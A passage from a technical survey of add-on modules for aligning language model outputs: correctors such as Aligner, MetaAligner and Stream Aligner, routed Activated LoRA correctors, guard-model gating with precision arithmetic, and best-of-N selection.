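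The left side is the loss we would minimize if we fine-tuned the whole composed system on the corrected answers. The last term on the right doesn't depend on $\phi$, so training can ignore it. Lowering the corrector's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the composed system's loss.

The ceiling can be very high. If an answer has 100 tokens and the upstream model gives each a probability of one half, the last term alone is about 69. The ceiling can also fall while the composed system gets worse. Suppose the upstream model writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the corrector turns A into the desired answer half the time and B 90% of the time. Users then get the desired answer in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66% of cases. If training on A raises its success rate to 80% but lowers B's to 30%, the ceiling falls from 1.20 to 0.73, but users get the desired answer in only 60% of cases.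 Training on several answers to the same query makes this less likely, but the inequality doesn't rule it out.

The derivation also takes the corrections as given. If the annotators had written bad corrections, the same loss would have trained the corrector to reproduce them, so the derivation doesn't show that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_o$. Nor does it show that the corrector works for upstream models whose answers were missing from the training data, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only experiments can show whether Aligner improves those models' output, and Ji and colleagues tested it on eleven models, including these two.

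### One answer before and after

One published example starts with an angry parent who had forbidden a daughter to watch YouTube and then caught her watching videos on her tablet. Alpaca-7B replied in one sentence that the parent should take away her tablet privileges.

Aligner-7B received the message and this reply, and returned a paragraph that first acknowledges the parent's anger. It then recommends an open conversation about the rules "instead of taking away her tablet privileges", and suggests a system for the daughter to earn the privileges back through responsible behavior. It ends with general remarks on communication and empathy.

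The new answer is warmer, and most readers will probably find it more thoughtful, but it reverses the advice, which is much more than a light edit. Traces of the original also remain. The parent never saw Alpaca's reply, so the corrected answer argues against a punishment that no one had suggested to them. It also says the daughter should earn back privileges that she hasn't lost under the new advice.

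In other examples the corrector copied much more. One user demanded Llama2-70B-Chat's social security number to steal its identity. Aligner-7B kept the opening of the model's refusal word for word, cut a rebuke about offensive language, and added advice on how the user could protect their own bank account. Another user asked GPT-4 for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 gave a mild example, then a reminder to be respectful. Aligner-7B kept only the reminder, which is arguably safer but no longer answers the question.

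### Turning the amount of correction up and down

These examples range from near-copies to complete rewrites. To look for the source of this difference, Ji and colleagues recorded Aligner's activations as it processed original answers and as it processed corrections, then extracted the main direction in which the two sets of activations differed.

Ji and colleagues first tracked activity along this direction in each layer while Aligner wrote the first 20 tokens of its output for two question-answer pairs. Aligner substantially corrected one answer and mostly copied the other. The activity differed mainly in the early layers, so they infer that those layers determine how much to change and later layers carry it out.

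The Aligner paper also describes adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, at varying strengths. It measures the effect as the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original answer into the output, divided by the original's length. This ratio rose almost linearly with the strength of the added direction ($R^2$ of about 0.93). Aligner copied the answer when the direction was subtracted most strongly, and changed far more of it than usual when the direction was added most strongly.

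The second experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes in the model, showing that a single direction can control how much Aligner edits. The inference about early layers rests only on observed activity patterns for two examples. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments on a corrector for mathematics and again found a nearly linear effect. They also found that more layers seemed to take part in the decision to correct, and attributed this to the difficulty of locating an error in a calculation.

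The measure reflects only how much the answer changes, so strengthening the correction doesn't necessarily improve the answer. Adjusting the strength could still be useful in practice. A developer who runs the corrector has access to its activations even if the upstream model is available only through an API, and could apply a weaker correction for one customer than for another.

### Asking the model to correct itself

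Instead of using a corrector, a developer can ask the upstream model to revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One used revision prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers according to written principles. The other, self-critique, had the model criticize its answer before improving it. The table gives net win rates against the original answers, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

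| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0 / +9.7 | +26.6 / +15.3 | +17.5 / +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0 / +24.1 | +30.1 / +14.4 | +36.6 / +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0 / +7.7 | +12.8 / −11.6 | +15.4 / +9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / +27.4 | +15.0 / +11.1 | +17.8 / +19.5 |

For the three smaller models, Aligner was better in every comparison except one, where the Constitutional AI prompts made Llama2-13B-Chat's answers more harmless but no more helpful. GPT-4 gained more helpfulness from criticizing itself than from Aligner, but less harmlessness. This is probably because GPT-4 had far more knowledge than a 7-billion-parameter corrector and could add more on a second attempt, but judged harm much as it had on the first. GPT-4 also did much of the judging in these tests and had written a large share of the corrections used to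 train Aligner, so its judgments could have favored both its own revisions and Aligner's.

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama2-Chat-70B. Their 7-billion-parameter corrector beat the large model's own revisions on six of seven criteria, with about a tenth of the inference compute. The exception was helpfulness on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preference judgments, where self-revision scored 57.6% and the corrector 54.7%.

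Self-revision can fail even when the model is told exactly what to fix. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested models on revising drafts toward a target word count after telling them how far off they were. Some changed the length too little, some responded differently to requests to cut and requests to add, and some barely edited the draft. Larger models were not consistently better, although Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the requested changes. These tests covered only word counts, but feedback on tone or safety is much vaguer, so there is little reason to expect models to follow it more exactly.

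### Selection, training and a less favorable test

Another alternative is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a selector picks one of $N$ answers from the large model. On eight open-weight models, Aligner's net lead over best-of-5 on BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, averaged about 12 points for helpfulness and 13 for harmlessness. Against best-of-10, the leads were about 12 and 15 points. Aligner also needs only one answer from the large model. Its lead didn't shrink when the selector had ten answers instead of five, although the extra choice should have helped the selector. This suggests that the selector's scores predicted the judges' preferences poorly, or that the results were noisy.

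For the comparison with training, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF and DPO, then set the results against the original Alpaca-7B with Aligner. When all of the methods learned from the correction data, Aligner's net leads were:

- 23.1 points for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness over SFT
- 24.4 and 21.9 points over RLHF
- 49.1 and 0.1 points over DPO

With three public preference datasets instead of the correction data, Aligner beat RLHF and DPO by between 3.4 and 33.3 points. The comparison with SFT is the most informative, because SFT also trains directly on good answers. It suggests that a helpful answer is easier to write from a draft. However, Aligner had the advantage that the composed system ran two models for every answer while the fine-tuned ones ran one, and also that its base models were newer than the original Llama model that Stanford used to build Alpaca-7B.

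Aligner did much worse in tests reported in *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a rival corrector. *DiffPO* trains its corrector on UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, several base models wrote six answers in all, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The corrector learned to turn any of the five lower-scoring answers into the highest-scoring one. To reduce delay, it predicts a block of tokens in parallel and refines it, instead of writing one token at a time.

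The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. AlpacaEval 2 is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, and harmlessness is ArmoRM's score on HH-RLHF.

| System | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone | 6.78 | 36.8% | 0.93 |
| Trained with DPO | 6.90 | 47.2% | 0.92 |
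| Best-of-4 | 6.89 | 45.1% | 0.92 |
| With Aligner | 4.82 | 32.5% | 0.96 |
| With MetaAligner | 4.50 | 20.8% | 0.91 |
| With DiffPO-8B | 7.02 | 36.4% | 0.93 |
| With DiffPO-9B | 7.40 | 55.8% | 0.98 |

Aligner made the answers slightly more harmless but considerably worse in general, while DPO and best-of-4 improved them. Ji and colleagues had reported gains on MT-Bench for all eleven of their upstream models, but most of those were weaker than Llama 3. Each MT-Bench question also has a follow-up, and Ji and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as a problem for future work.

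The two DiffPO rows suggest that a corrector's gains depend partly on the model it started from. DiffPO-8B started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model whose answers it was correcting. It raised the MT-Bench score by 0.24 points but did not improve the AlpacaEval win rate. DiffPO-9B started from Gemma 2 9B and gained 19 points on AlpacaEval. Much of this larger gain may come from Gemma's own ability to answer the questions. A fair test would include Gemma's answers without the Llama drafts. The harmlessness scores also favor DiffPO, because the reward model that assigned them also chose DiffPO's training targets.

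### Correctors before Aligner

The idea of a separate corrector goes back at least to Self-Corrector, a method from 2022. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes tests of the method on writing programs for mathematical problems, writing sentences with required words, and reducing toxicity. The generator samples many drafts, a scoring function ranks them, and the corrector learns to turn weaker drafts into stronger ones. The corrector can then revise the same text several times. A trained corrector also worked with larger generators than the one it had trained on, which anticipated the later claim that one module can serve many models.

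*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) describes LMCor, a corrector with only 250 million parameters. It reads the source text and five candidates from PaLM-62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, and writes a single output that can combine the best parts of each. If one candidate gets "American" right and another "the Nobel", LMCor can use both, whereas a selector has to take one candidate with all its errors.

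In grammar correction, PaLM-62B alone scored 59.9 on a measure that penalizes wrong edits more than missed ones. A model of LMCor's size, fine-tuned for the task without PaLM's drafts, scored 59.4. LMCor scored 62.5, so the two models clearly complemented each other. On other tasks, most of the improvement over PaLM seems to have come from the small model. For turning restaurant data into short descriptions, LMCor raised PaLM's score from 35.1 to 45.6, but the small fine-tuned model reached 45.3 by itself. For summarizing news articles, the small model did slightly better without PaLM's drafts than with them.

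Vernikos and colleagues also attached the grammar corrector to other sizes of PaLM without retraining it. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 61.9, while the 540-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.4 to 65.2. A fixed corrector seems to bring different models closer to its own level of performance, which helps a weak model a lot but doesn't help a strong one.

LMCor works from several drafts of an answer and needs a separate training set with reference outputs for each task. Aligner uses a single draft and trains on general corrections instead of reference outputs, so that one training run can cover open-ended conversation.

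### Correcting for more than one aim

Aligner is designed to make answers more helpful and harmless, but it can also follow further instructions to some extent. When Ji and colleagues told it to prioritize empathy, its corrections of GPT-4's answers beat those it made without the instruction by a net 17.7 points. The same approach gained 21.7 points for helpfulness but only 0.2 for harmlessness.

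MetaAligner is trained with such instructions. Each prompt names the aims of the correction, such as "harmless", "humorous" or "professional". Yang and colleagues built the training data from preference pairs with a separate judgment for each aim. If answer A is more helpful and answer B more harmless, the pair gives two training examples: turning B into A for helpfulness, and turning A into B for harmlessness. An ordinary preference dataset records only which answer is better overall, so it would lose half of this information.

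After the warm-up on copying, MetaAligner trains on pairs of answers that are equally good on the named aims, and then on pairs where one answer is better. The middle step matters more than the warm-up, since removing it lowered scores by about 3.5 points on each of two datasets. Yang and colleagues trained versions with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on ten upstream models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Most scores rose, although the smallest version made Claude's answers slightly less harmless.

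They also trained an Aligner on a single aim for each dataset and compared it with MetaAligner, using Llama2-Chat-7B as the upstream model. The two performed almost equally on those single aims, so MetaAligner's ability to handle several aims barely reduced its performance on any one of them. For helpfulness, Aligner won 81.9% of comparisons with reference answers and MetaAligner won 82.0%. For following instructions, Aligner won 52.4% and MetaAligner 51.3%. MetaAligner's overall lead of 6 to 7 points came from the aims on which Aligner had not been trained.

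The prompts can also include aims that never appeared in training. With the 7-billion-parameter version, adding "specific" to the list raised Llama2-Chat-70B's win rate on specificity by 25 points, and adding "readable" raised its win rate on readability by 17.5 points. Some aims conflicted. For example, asking for fairness made the answers less readable and less factual. The 1.1-billion-parameter version brought little improvement on most new aims, probably because it was too small to make much use of unfamiliar instructions.

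### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. If the upstream model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, everything after it may be wrong, and the corrector, which is weaker at mathematics, has to redo the work. Stream Aligner corrects each sentence as it is written. The corrector copies or rewrites the sentence, and the larger upstream model continues reasoning from the corrected version. Users can also begin reading after the first sentence.

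Correction worked fairly well in mathematics. On the three easier levels of the MATH benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 6.1 points, and an 8-billion-parameter one raised it by 11.3. The stronger Llama3-70B-Instruct gained about 3.5 points from the 8-billion-parameter corrector. A 70-billion-parameter corrector was little better at first, adding 3.6 points after 15 rounds. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that the corrector mostly draws out knowledge already in the upstream model.

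The results for conversation are less convincing because they depend largely on which round of correction is reported. The headline figures, for Llama2-70B-Chat with a 2-billion-parameter corrector, are net gains of 41.2 points in helpfulness and 36.0 in harmlessness, both from round seven. After three rounds, the gains were 76.1 and 9.7 points. After six, the answers were still far more helpful than the originals but 12 points less harmless, and correction made harmlessness worse in six of the seven results before round seven. By round ten, the gain in helpfulness had dropped to 9.9 points, which Lou and colleagues attribute to increasingly wordy answers.

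Lou and colleagues report gains of only 21.3 and 7.2 points for Aligner in the same comparison. Ji and colleagues published the same numbers for the 2-billion-parameter Aligner, but they tested it on HarmfulQA, which is not the question set Lou and colleagues describe. The two correctors may therefore not have been tested on the same questions.

Stream Aligner needs only text, but the upstream model has to continue an edited answer. Current flagship APIs from Anthropic and Google reject this technique, called prefilling. A developer could paste the partial answer into an ordinary message and ask for the next sentence, though the model might start over or rephrase the existing text. The method is therefore a much safer choice for open-weight models.

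In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), a small alignment model adjusts the upstream model's output token by token as it is generated. This avoids Aligner's delay before the first word but requires access to token probabilities.

### Correctors in 2026

Recent correctors tend to divide the work between specialized parts. *FactCorrector* (2026) deals with factual errors in long answers. A critic model gives feedback on the answer, which can be a score or a written comment, and a second model uses it to write the revision. Aligner does both jobs in one pass. Separating them makes the feedback easier to inspect and lets a developer replace the critic without retraining the model that writes the revision.

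*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, largely from IBM, with separate correctors for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior, violence and general harm. A router picks one corrector for each harmful answer, so only one type of harm is corrected per answer. The router and correctors are all adapters on the upstream model, and each becomes active only after a special sequence of tokens. The model can therefore reuse the computations it has already stored for the conversation, whereas an external corrector would have to process the whole text again. The design needs the upstream model's weights, so it doesn't work with a closed API.

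Campbell and colleagues trained the correctors on pairs of harmful and safe answers from three public datasets, using IBM's Granite 3.3 models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Two judge models then compared the corrected answers with the harmful originals. The trained correctors did well, but so did ordinary instruction-tuned Granite models when prompted to correct the harm. Aligner's designers had needed 50,000 corrections to teach Llama 2 this skill. A small current model with a good prompt may now be enough to remove plainly harmful content, and is worth trying before training a corrector.

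## Deciding when a module should act

Most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless, and most of its answers need no correction. A corrector that processes every answer therefore works mainly on good answers, and each time it may drop a fact or weaken good advice. A gate limits this damage by selecting which answers go to the corrector. But gates make mistakes too, and when harmful answers are rare, most of the answers a gate flags will be good.

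### Ten thousand answers

Suppose an upstream model writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The gate is Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives its recall on English answers, the share of unsafe answers it flags, as 69%. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers it flags by mistake, is 11%. At these rates the 10,000 answers divide as follows:

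| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Good answers | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |

The corrector receives 1,158 answers, and only 69 of them, about 6%, need correcting. This share is the gate's precision. If $p$ is the share of harmful answers in the traffic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

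When $p$ is 1%, better recall hardly improves precision. A gate that caught all 100 harmful answers would have a precision of 8% if its false-positive rate stayed at 11%. At a recall of 69%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.7% for half of the flagged answers to be harmful.

Meta's rates are averages over 13 hazard categories on an in-house test set. A typical customer's traffic may be easier to classify, since the test set may well contain more borderline answers. A developer can estimate the gate's false-positive rate on their own traffic by running it on a few thousand ordinary answers. Nearly all of them will be good, so the share that the gate flags will be close to that rate.

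Precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in deployment, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard model has a precision of 99.03%, a recall of 96.70% and a false-positive rate of 9.05% on prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark. These figures are consistent only if about nine in ten of the prompts are harmful. If 1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 10%.

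The harm from false alarms depends on what the corrector does to good answers. Let $b$ be the benefit of repairing one harmful answer and $c$ the average harm from one needless correction, and assume that every repair works. The gated corrector in the example then does more good than harm if $69b > 1{,}089c$, which means $b$ must be more than about 16 times $c$. Removing the gate would repair 31 more harmful answers but add 8,811 needless corrections, so it would help only if $b$ were more than about 284 times $c$. A corrector that almost never spoils a good answer might meet that condition, and would then do better without this gate.

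Checking final answers also seems harder than checking prompts. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that models write before answering, and on final answers. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. On final answers, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped to 29.89%. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had far more false positives than misses at every stage.

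### Leaving the decision to the corrector

The simplest design has no separate gate, and the corrector learns to copy good answers, as Aligner does. This requires only one model, but that model has to write out the whole answer again even when nothing changes. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5b Harm Correction LoRA* describes a corrector that avoids this by returning an empty string when the answer is already safe. The application can then deliver the original, which saves time and removes the risk of a copying error.

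In either version, the corrector has to recognize a bad answer before it can fix one. Azmat and colleagues treat this ability as a prerequisite for alignment. In their comparison, one released corrector, ethical-aligner, rewrote almost every answer. It came from a team whose design uses a separate model to decide whether an answer needs correcting.

### A classifier that calls the corrector

*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) pairs each corrector with a small classifier called an inspector. Despite the similar name, this system is separate from Aligner. It has three pairs, one each for ethical language, factual accuracy and helpfulness.

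All the training data is synthetic. For each aim, Ngweta and colleagues gave Falcon-40B, an open-weight model that had only been pretrained, a few written principles and five worked examples, and had it produce a bad answer and an improved one to each question. This produced over 100,000 triples per aim, each containing a question and its two answers. The correctors, all small models of up to about 3 billion parameters, learned to turn the bad answer into the improved one. The inspectors, built on the 2018 language model BERT, learned to score bad answers as 0 and improved ones as 1.

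At run time, all three inspectors score the answer. If a score is below 0.5, the system calls the matching corrector. The inspectors score the text again after each correction, because a correction may also fix or cause another problem. The system starts with the aim that has the lowest average score across the current batch, so how it corrects an answer can depend on the other answers in that batch.

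The threshold of 0.5 suits the training data, in which half of the answers were bad, but is much less suitable for a well-behaved upstream model. If an inspector's scores are accurate for an even mixture of good and bad answers, and just 1% of the answers in traffic are bad, then an answer that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being bad. The score would have to fall to about 0.01 before that chance reached one half.

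Ngweta and colleagues explain why small correctors might be enough with a simple model, in which the upstream model's internal representation of its answer is a sum of content and style:

$$\varphi(x) = f(x) + \sum_{k} \theta_k T_k(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the content, which takes a large model to learn, each $T_k(x)$ is a style, such as politeness, and $\theta_k$ is the strength of that style. A corrector receives $\varphi(x)$, which already contains the content, so it only has to learn $T_k$. In a simulation with two styles, 500 examples were enough to train the correctors. But when the two styles conflicted, each correction undid the other, and five rounds of correction never brought both scores above the target. The real correctors mostly helped one another. On answers from Llama-2-70B, the first corrector applied produced most of the improvement in all three scores.

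Accuracy is mostly a matter of content, so under this model a small corrector should struggle to improve it. Consistent with this, when Ngweta and colleagues applied the factuality correctors to every answer, with no inspector, GPT-4 preferred the corrected version to the original in only 39% to 57% of comparisons, and below 50% in eight of twelve tests. With all three pairs running together, GPT-4 preferred the corrected answers in 63% to 84% of comparisons.

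The inspectors may not explain the difference, because the full system also included the helpfulness correctors. These correctors alone, applied to every answer without an inspector, won 71% to 86% and beat the full system's figure in all twelve tests, though the two sets of tests may not have used the same questions. Measuring what the inspectors contribute would require testing the same three correctors on the same answers, with and without inspectors.

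The full system won 20% to 39% of comparisons against the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on four relevant categories of BeaverTails. The best version won 60% to 65% on Ngweta and colleagues' own synthetic questions. This difference suggests that the correctors learned the style of their training data better than the general task.

### A router with six correctors

The framework by Campbell and colleagues replaces the three yes-or-no inspectors with one router. The router reads the request and the answer, assigns a probability to each type of harm and calls the corrector for the most likely one. If it finds no harm, the system can return the original answer. Adding a seventh corrector requires retraining the router but not the other six correctors.

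Training minimizes the sum of two losses. In the notation used for Aligner, with $h$ as the correct harm label, the loss for one example is

$$L(\omega, \theta) = -\,w_h \log R_\omega(h \mid x, y_o) \;-\; \log C_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_o)$$

$R_\omega$ is the router, and $C_\theta$ is the corrector that the router selected. The class weight $w_h$ is the number of examples in the rarest class divided by the number in class $h$, so that common harms don't dominate training. The router's parameters $\omega$ appear only in the first term and the correctors' parameters $\theta$ only in the second, so each term directly affects only one set of parameters.

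However, the router decides which corrector learns from each example, and this seems to matter. With the 2-billion-parameter Granite model on SafeRLHF, one of the three test datasets, the corrected answers won an average of 91% of comparisons with the harmful originals when the correctors were trained first and then frozen. The average was 78% when the correctors kept training alongside the router, and 85% when everything was trained together from scratch. A likely reason is that an early routing mistake teaches, for example, the profanity corrector to fix violence. Routing was about equally accurate in all three cases.

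### Reusing the model's own computation

Campbell and colleagues' adapters can reuse the upstream model's computation because they are of a type called Activated LoRA.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, computes two sets of numbers for every token it reads, called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on the earlier text. The model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter, a widely used type, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. This changes the keys and values of every token in the conversation, so the adapter can't reuse the upstream model's cache and has to process the whole text again.

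Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, solved this by leaving the weights alone until the point where the adapter is called:

$$W_t = \begin{cases} W_0 & \text{if } t < t_{\text{invoke}} \\ W_0 + AB & \text{if } t \geq t_{\text{invoke}} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is a token's position and $t_{\text{invoke}}$ is where a short activation sequence begins. Tokens before that point keep the keys and values that the upstream model already computed. For $T$ tokens of cached conversation and $N$ new ones, the work before the adapter's first output token grows with $T \times N$, compared with $(T+N)^2$ for ordinary LoRA. With 10,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones, that is 1 million units of work compared with 102 million.

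Measured speedups are smaller than these formulas predict because much of the work in a model doesn't follow them. Greenewald and colleagues found that checking an answer with Activated LoRA was up to 35 times faster than with LoRA, depending on the model and the length of the prompt. Activated LoRA sometimes needs larger matrices to reach the same accuracy because the adapter can't change how the model processes the earlier text.

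The sharing works in both directions. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how to add this sharing to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM normally labels each block of cache with the adapter that produced it, so that no other adapter will use it by mistake. Dropping the label for the part before activation lets the upstream model reuse the cache from an adapter that has just checked a request, and so begin answering at once. However, the upstream model has to reread a corrected answer before the next turn, because the adapter wrote it with altered weights.

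Campbell and colleagues timed five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card, calling the router and a corrector at every turn. The delay before the first token stayed constant from turn to turn with Activated LoRA, whereas with ordinary LoRA it grew as the conversation got longer.

### How well routing and correction worked

The trained routers reached F1 scores above 80% on all three datasets. The 2-billion-parameter router beat nearly all the larger models that Campbell and colleagues prompted to do the same job. Only a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model came close, on two of the datasets.

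Granite Guardian 3.1, a guard model from IBM, produced the labels, so the F1 scores measure agreement with that model, which may differ from people's judgment. The test answers were also the unsafe halves of safe-unsafe pairs, so the scores mainly measure how well the router distinguishes profanity from violence or bias. They provide little evidence of how often it would send a good answer for correction, which was the main problem in the example of 10,000 answers.

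The table gives the corrections' win rates against the harmful originals, averaged over the six harms. The figures are for the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 and come from Llama 70B, one of the two judges.

| System | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Granite with a correction prompt | 95.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Separate trained correctors, no router | 96.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
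| Router with trained correctors | 85.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |

Adding the router lowered the trained correctors' win rate on every dataset, by 11 points on BeaverTails. The router presumably sent some answers to the wrong corrector or misclassified them as harmless. Win rates also depended on the judge. For sexual content on BeaverTails, Llama 70B preferred the separate corrector's version 88% of the time, while the second judge, from the Mistral family, preferred it only 56% of the time.

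These comparisons are easy to win, since a polite refusal would probably also beat a harmful answer on harmlessness. Campbell and colleagues note that judging one kind of harm can fail to show whether the corrected answer is still relevant to the request.

### What a closed model can use

The router and correctors take only text as input, so a developer who can't load them into a closed model could run them on an open-weight Granite model and pass it the closed model's answers. Campbell and colleagues point out that this setup loses the cache shared with the upstream model. Granite should still need to process the conversation only once, because the router and the chosen corrector can share Granite's own cache.

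IBM has released a corrector that works this way. Granite Guardian 3.2 first labels the answer, then rewrites it with an ordinary LoRA adapter switched on. In IBM's tests on its own data, judges preferred the corrected answers from 75% of the time for unethical behavior to 99.5% for social bias. The original answers came from a pretrained-only Granite model, which needs much more correction than a current commercial model.

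In IBM's example, a user imagines being a film character who is covering up a crime and asks what they would do if someone noticed. The answer is to kill the witness with a gun or knife, and the guard model labels it violent with high confidence. A screenwriter might have wanted that answer. A developer who adds such a gate to a closed model also adopts the guard model's definition of harm.

### Guard models

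Guard models such as Llama Guard only label text. They can be used to decide when a corrector runs, but many applications just block the flagged text. The three main open-weight families of guard models differ mostly in who sets the rules.

Llama Guard 4, the latest in the series according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, sorts unsafe text into 14 fixed categories. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the code of each category that applies. One category covers specialized medical, legal and financial advice, so a medical application would have to ignore that code or block much of its own output. The classifier is also much less sensitive outside English, with 43% recall and a 3% false-positive rate across seven other languages.

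Granite Guardian judges text against one criterion at a time, answering yes or no. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) describes the current version, which can write out its reasoning before the verdict or skip it to save time. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* presents it as suitable for prompts and responses from any AI model. Developers can write their own criteria, but IBM says these need testing. It also says it has trained and tested the models only on English. One of the built-in criteria is evasiveness, meaning a failure to engage without sufficient reason. A gate with this criterion could call a corrector for needless refusals, which a harm classifier would pass as safe. For tight limits on time and cost, IBM suggests a 38-million-parameter model that recognizes hate, abuse and profanity. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* offers the yes-or-no judge as an adapter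 for the small Granite 4.0 Micro model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's whole policy as text and reasons about whether it covers the case, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the accuracy of the 120b and 20b versions as 46.3% and 43.6% when applying several policies at once. GPT-5, with reasoning, scored 43.2%. These scores look worse than they are because an answer counts only if every label is right. A model that got each of ten policies right 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in 48% of cases.

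OpenAI reports two drawbacks to this flexible approach. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better, and reasoning about every piece of content takes a lot of time and computation. The larger version needs its own data-center GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower internal model of this kind examines.

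The same arrangement would help with the 10,000 answers. Suppose a slower model re-examined only the 1,158 flagged ones, confirmed 90% of the harmful answers and cleared 90% of the good ones. The corrector would receive 62 harmful answers and 109 good ones, so precision would rise from 6% to 36%, but seven more harmful answers would be missed. In practice, two classifiers often make mistakes on the same borderline texts, which would reduce the gain.

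### Blocking or correcting

A developer can also choose where to block. Meta notes that checking the request catches problems before the model writes anything, while checking the answer gives the model a chance to handle a risky request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

When a module blocks an answer, the user gets a refusal or a standard message, but when it corrects one, the user gets another answer, usually with no sign of the change. In the example with Llama Guard alone, blocking withholds 1,089 good answers, or one in nine. Those users know that something went wrong and can rephrase or complain. If a corrector received those answers instead and copied 80% of them, 871 users would get the original answer and 218 would get an altered one, perhaps worse, without knowing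 it had been changed.

Blocking is more reliable than correction for the 69 harmful answers that the gate catches, because none of them reaches the user. A corrector that repairs 90% of them lets about seven through in some form. IBM says that a correction is not guaranteed to be safe, and recommends checking the corrected text with the guard model again. A sensible policy would be to block answers where one failure could be disastrous, such as instructions for weapons, and to correct problems such as profanity or a biased remark in an otherwise useful answer.

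If the corrector copies a good answer that the gate flagged by mistake, the same gate will normally flag the copy in the second check too. Blocking everything that fails the second check would therefore still withhold those 871 good answers. Using a different classifier for the second check would avoid some of this. If a corrector like IBM's returns an empty string after a flag, the gate and the corrector disagree, and a developer could deliver the original answer when the gate's confidence was low and block it when the confidence was high.

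## Choosing among several sampled answers

A corrector can spoil a good answer because it writes new text. A selector avoids this risk by returning one of the upstream model's own answers unchanged. The standard method is best-of-$N$ sampling:

1. Send the request $N$ times and collect the answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$.
2. Score each answer with a reward model, $\hat r(x, y_i)$.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

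Best-of-$N$ needs no access beyond repeated sampling, and the reward model can be a small open-weight one on the developer's own hardware. The upstream model must generate $N$ answers for every one delivered. Aligner beat best-of-$N$ in its designers' own tests but did worse than best-of-4 on general questions in the DiffPO tests.

### How far selection moves the output

The answers the upstream model might give to a request can be ranked by score, with an answer's position $u$ running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, scaled so that a single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $N$ answers lands below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Its position therefore has density $N u^{N-1}$, which never exceeds $N$, so best-of-$N$ can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the upstream model gives a dangerous answer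 to some request once in 100,000 tries, best-of-16 will give one at most 16 times in 100,000, even with a terrible reward model.

The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new system delivers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Averaging $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over the winner's position gives the right-hand side of

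$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) \;\leq\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

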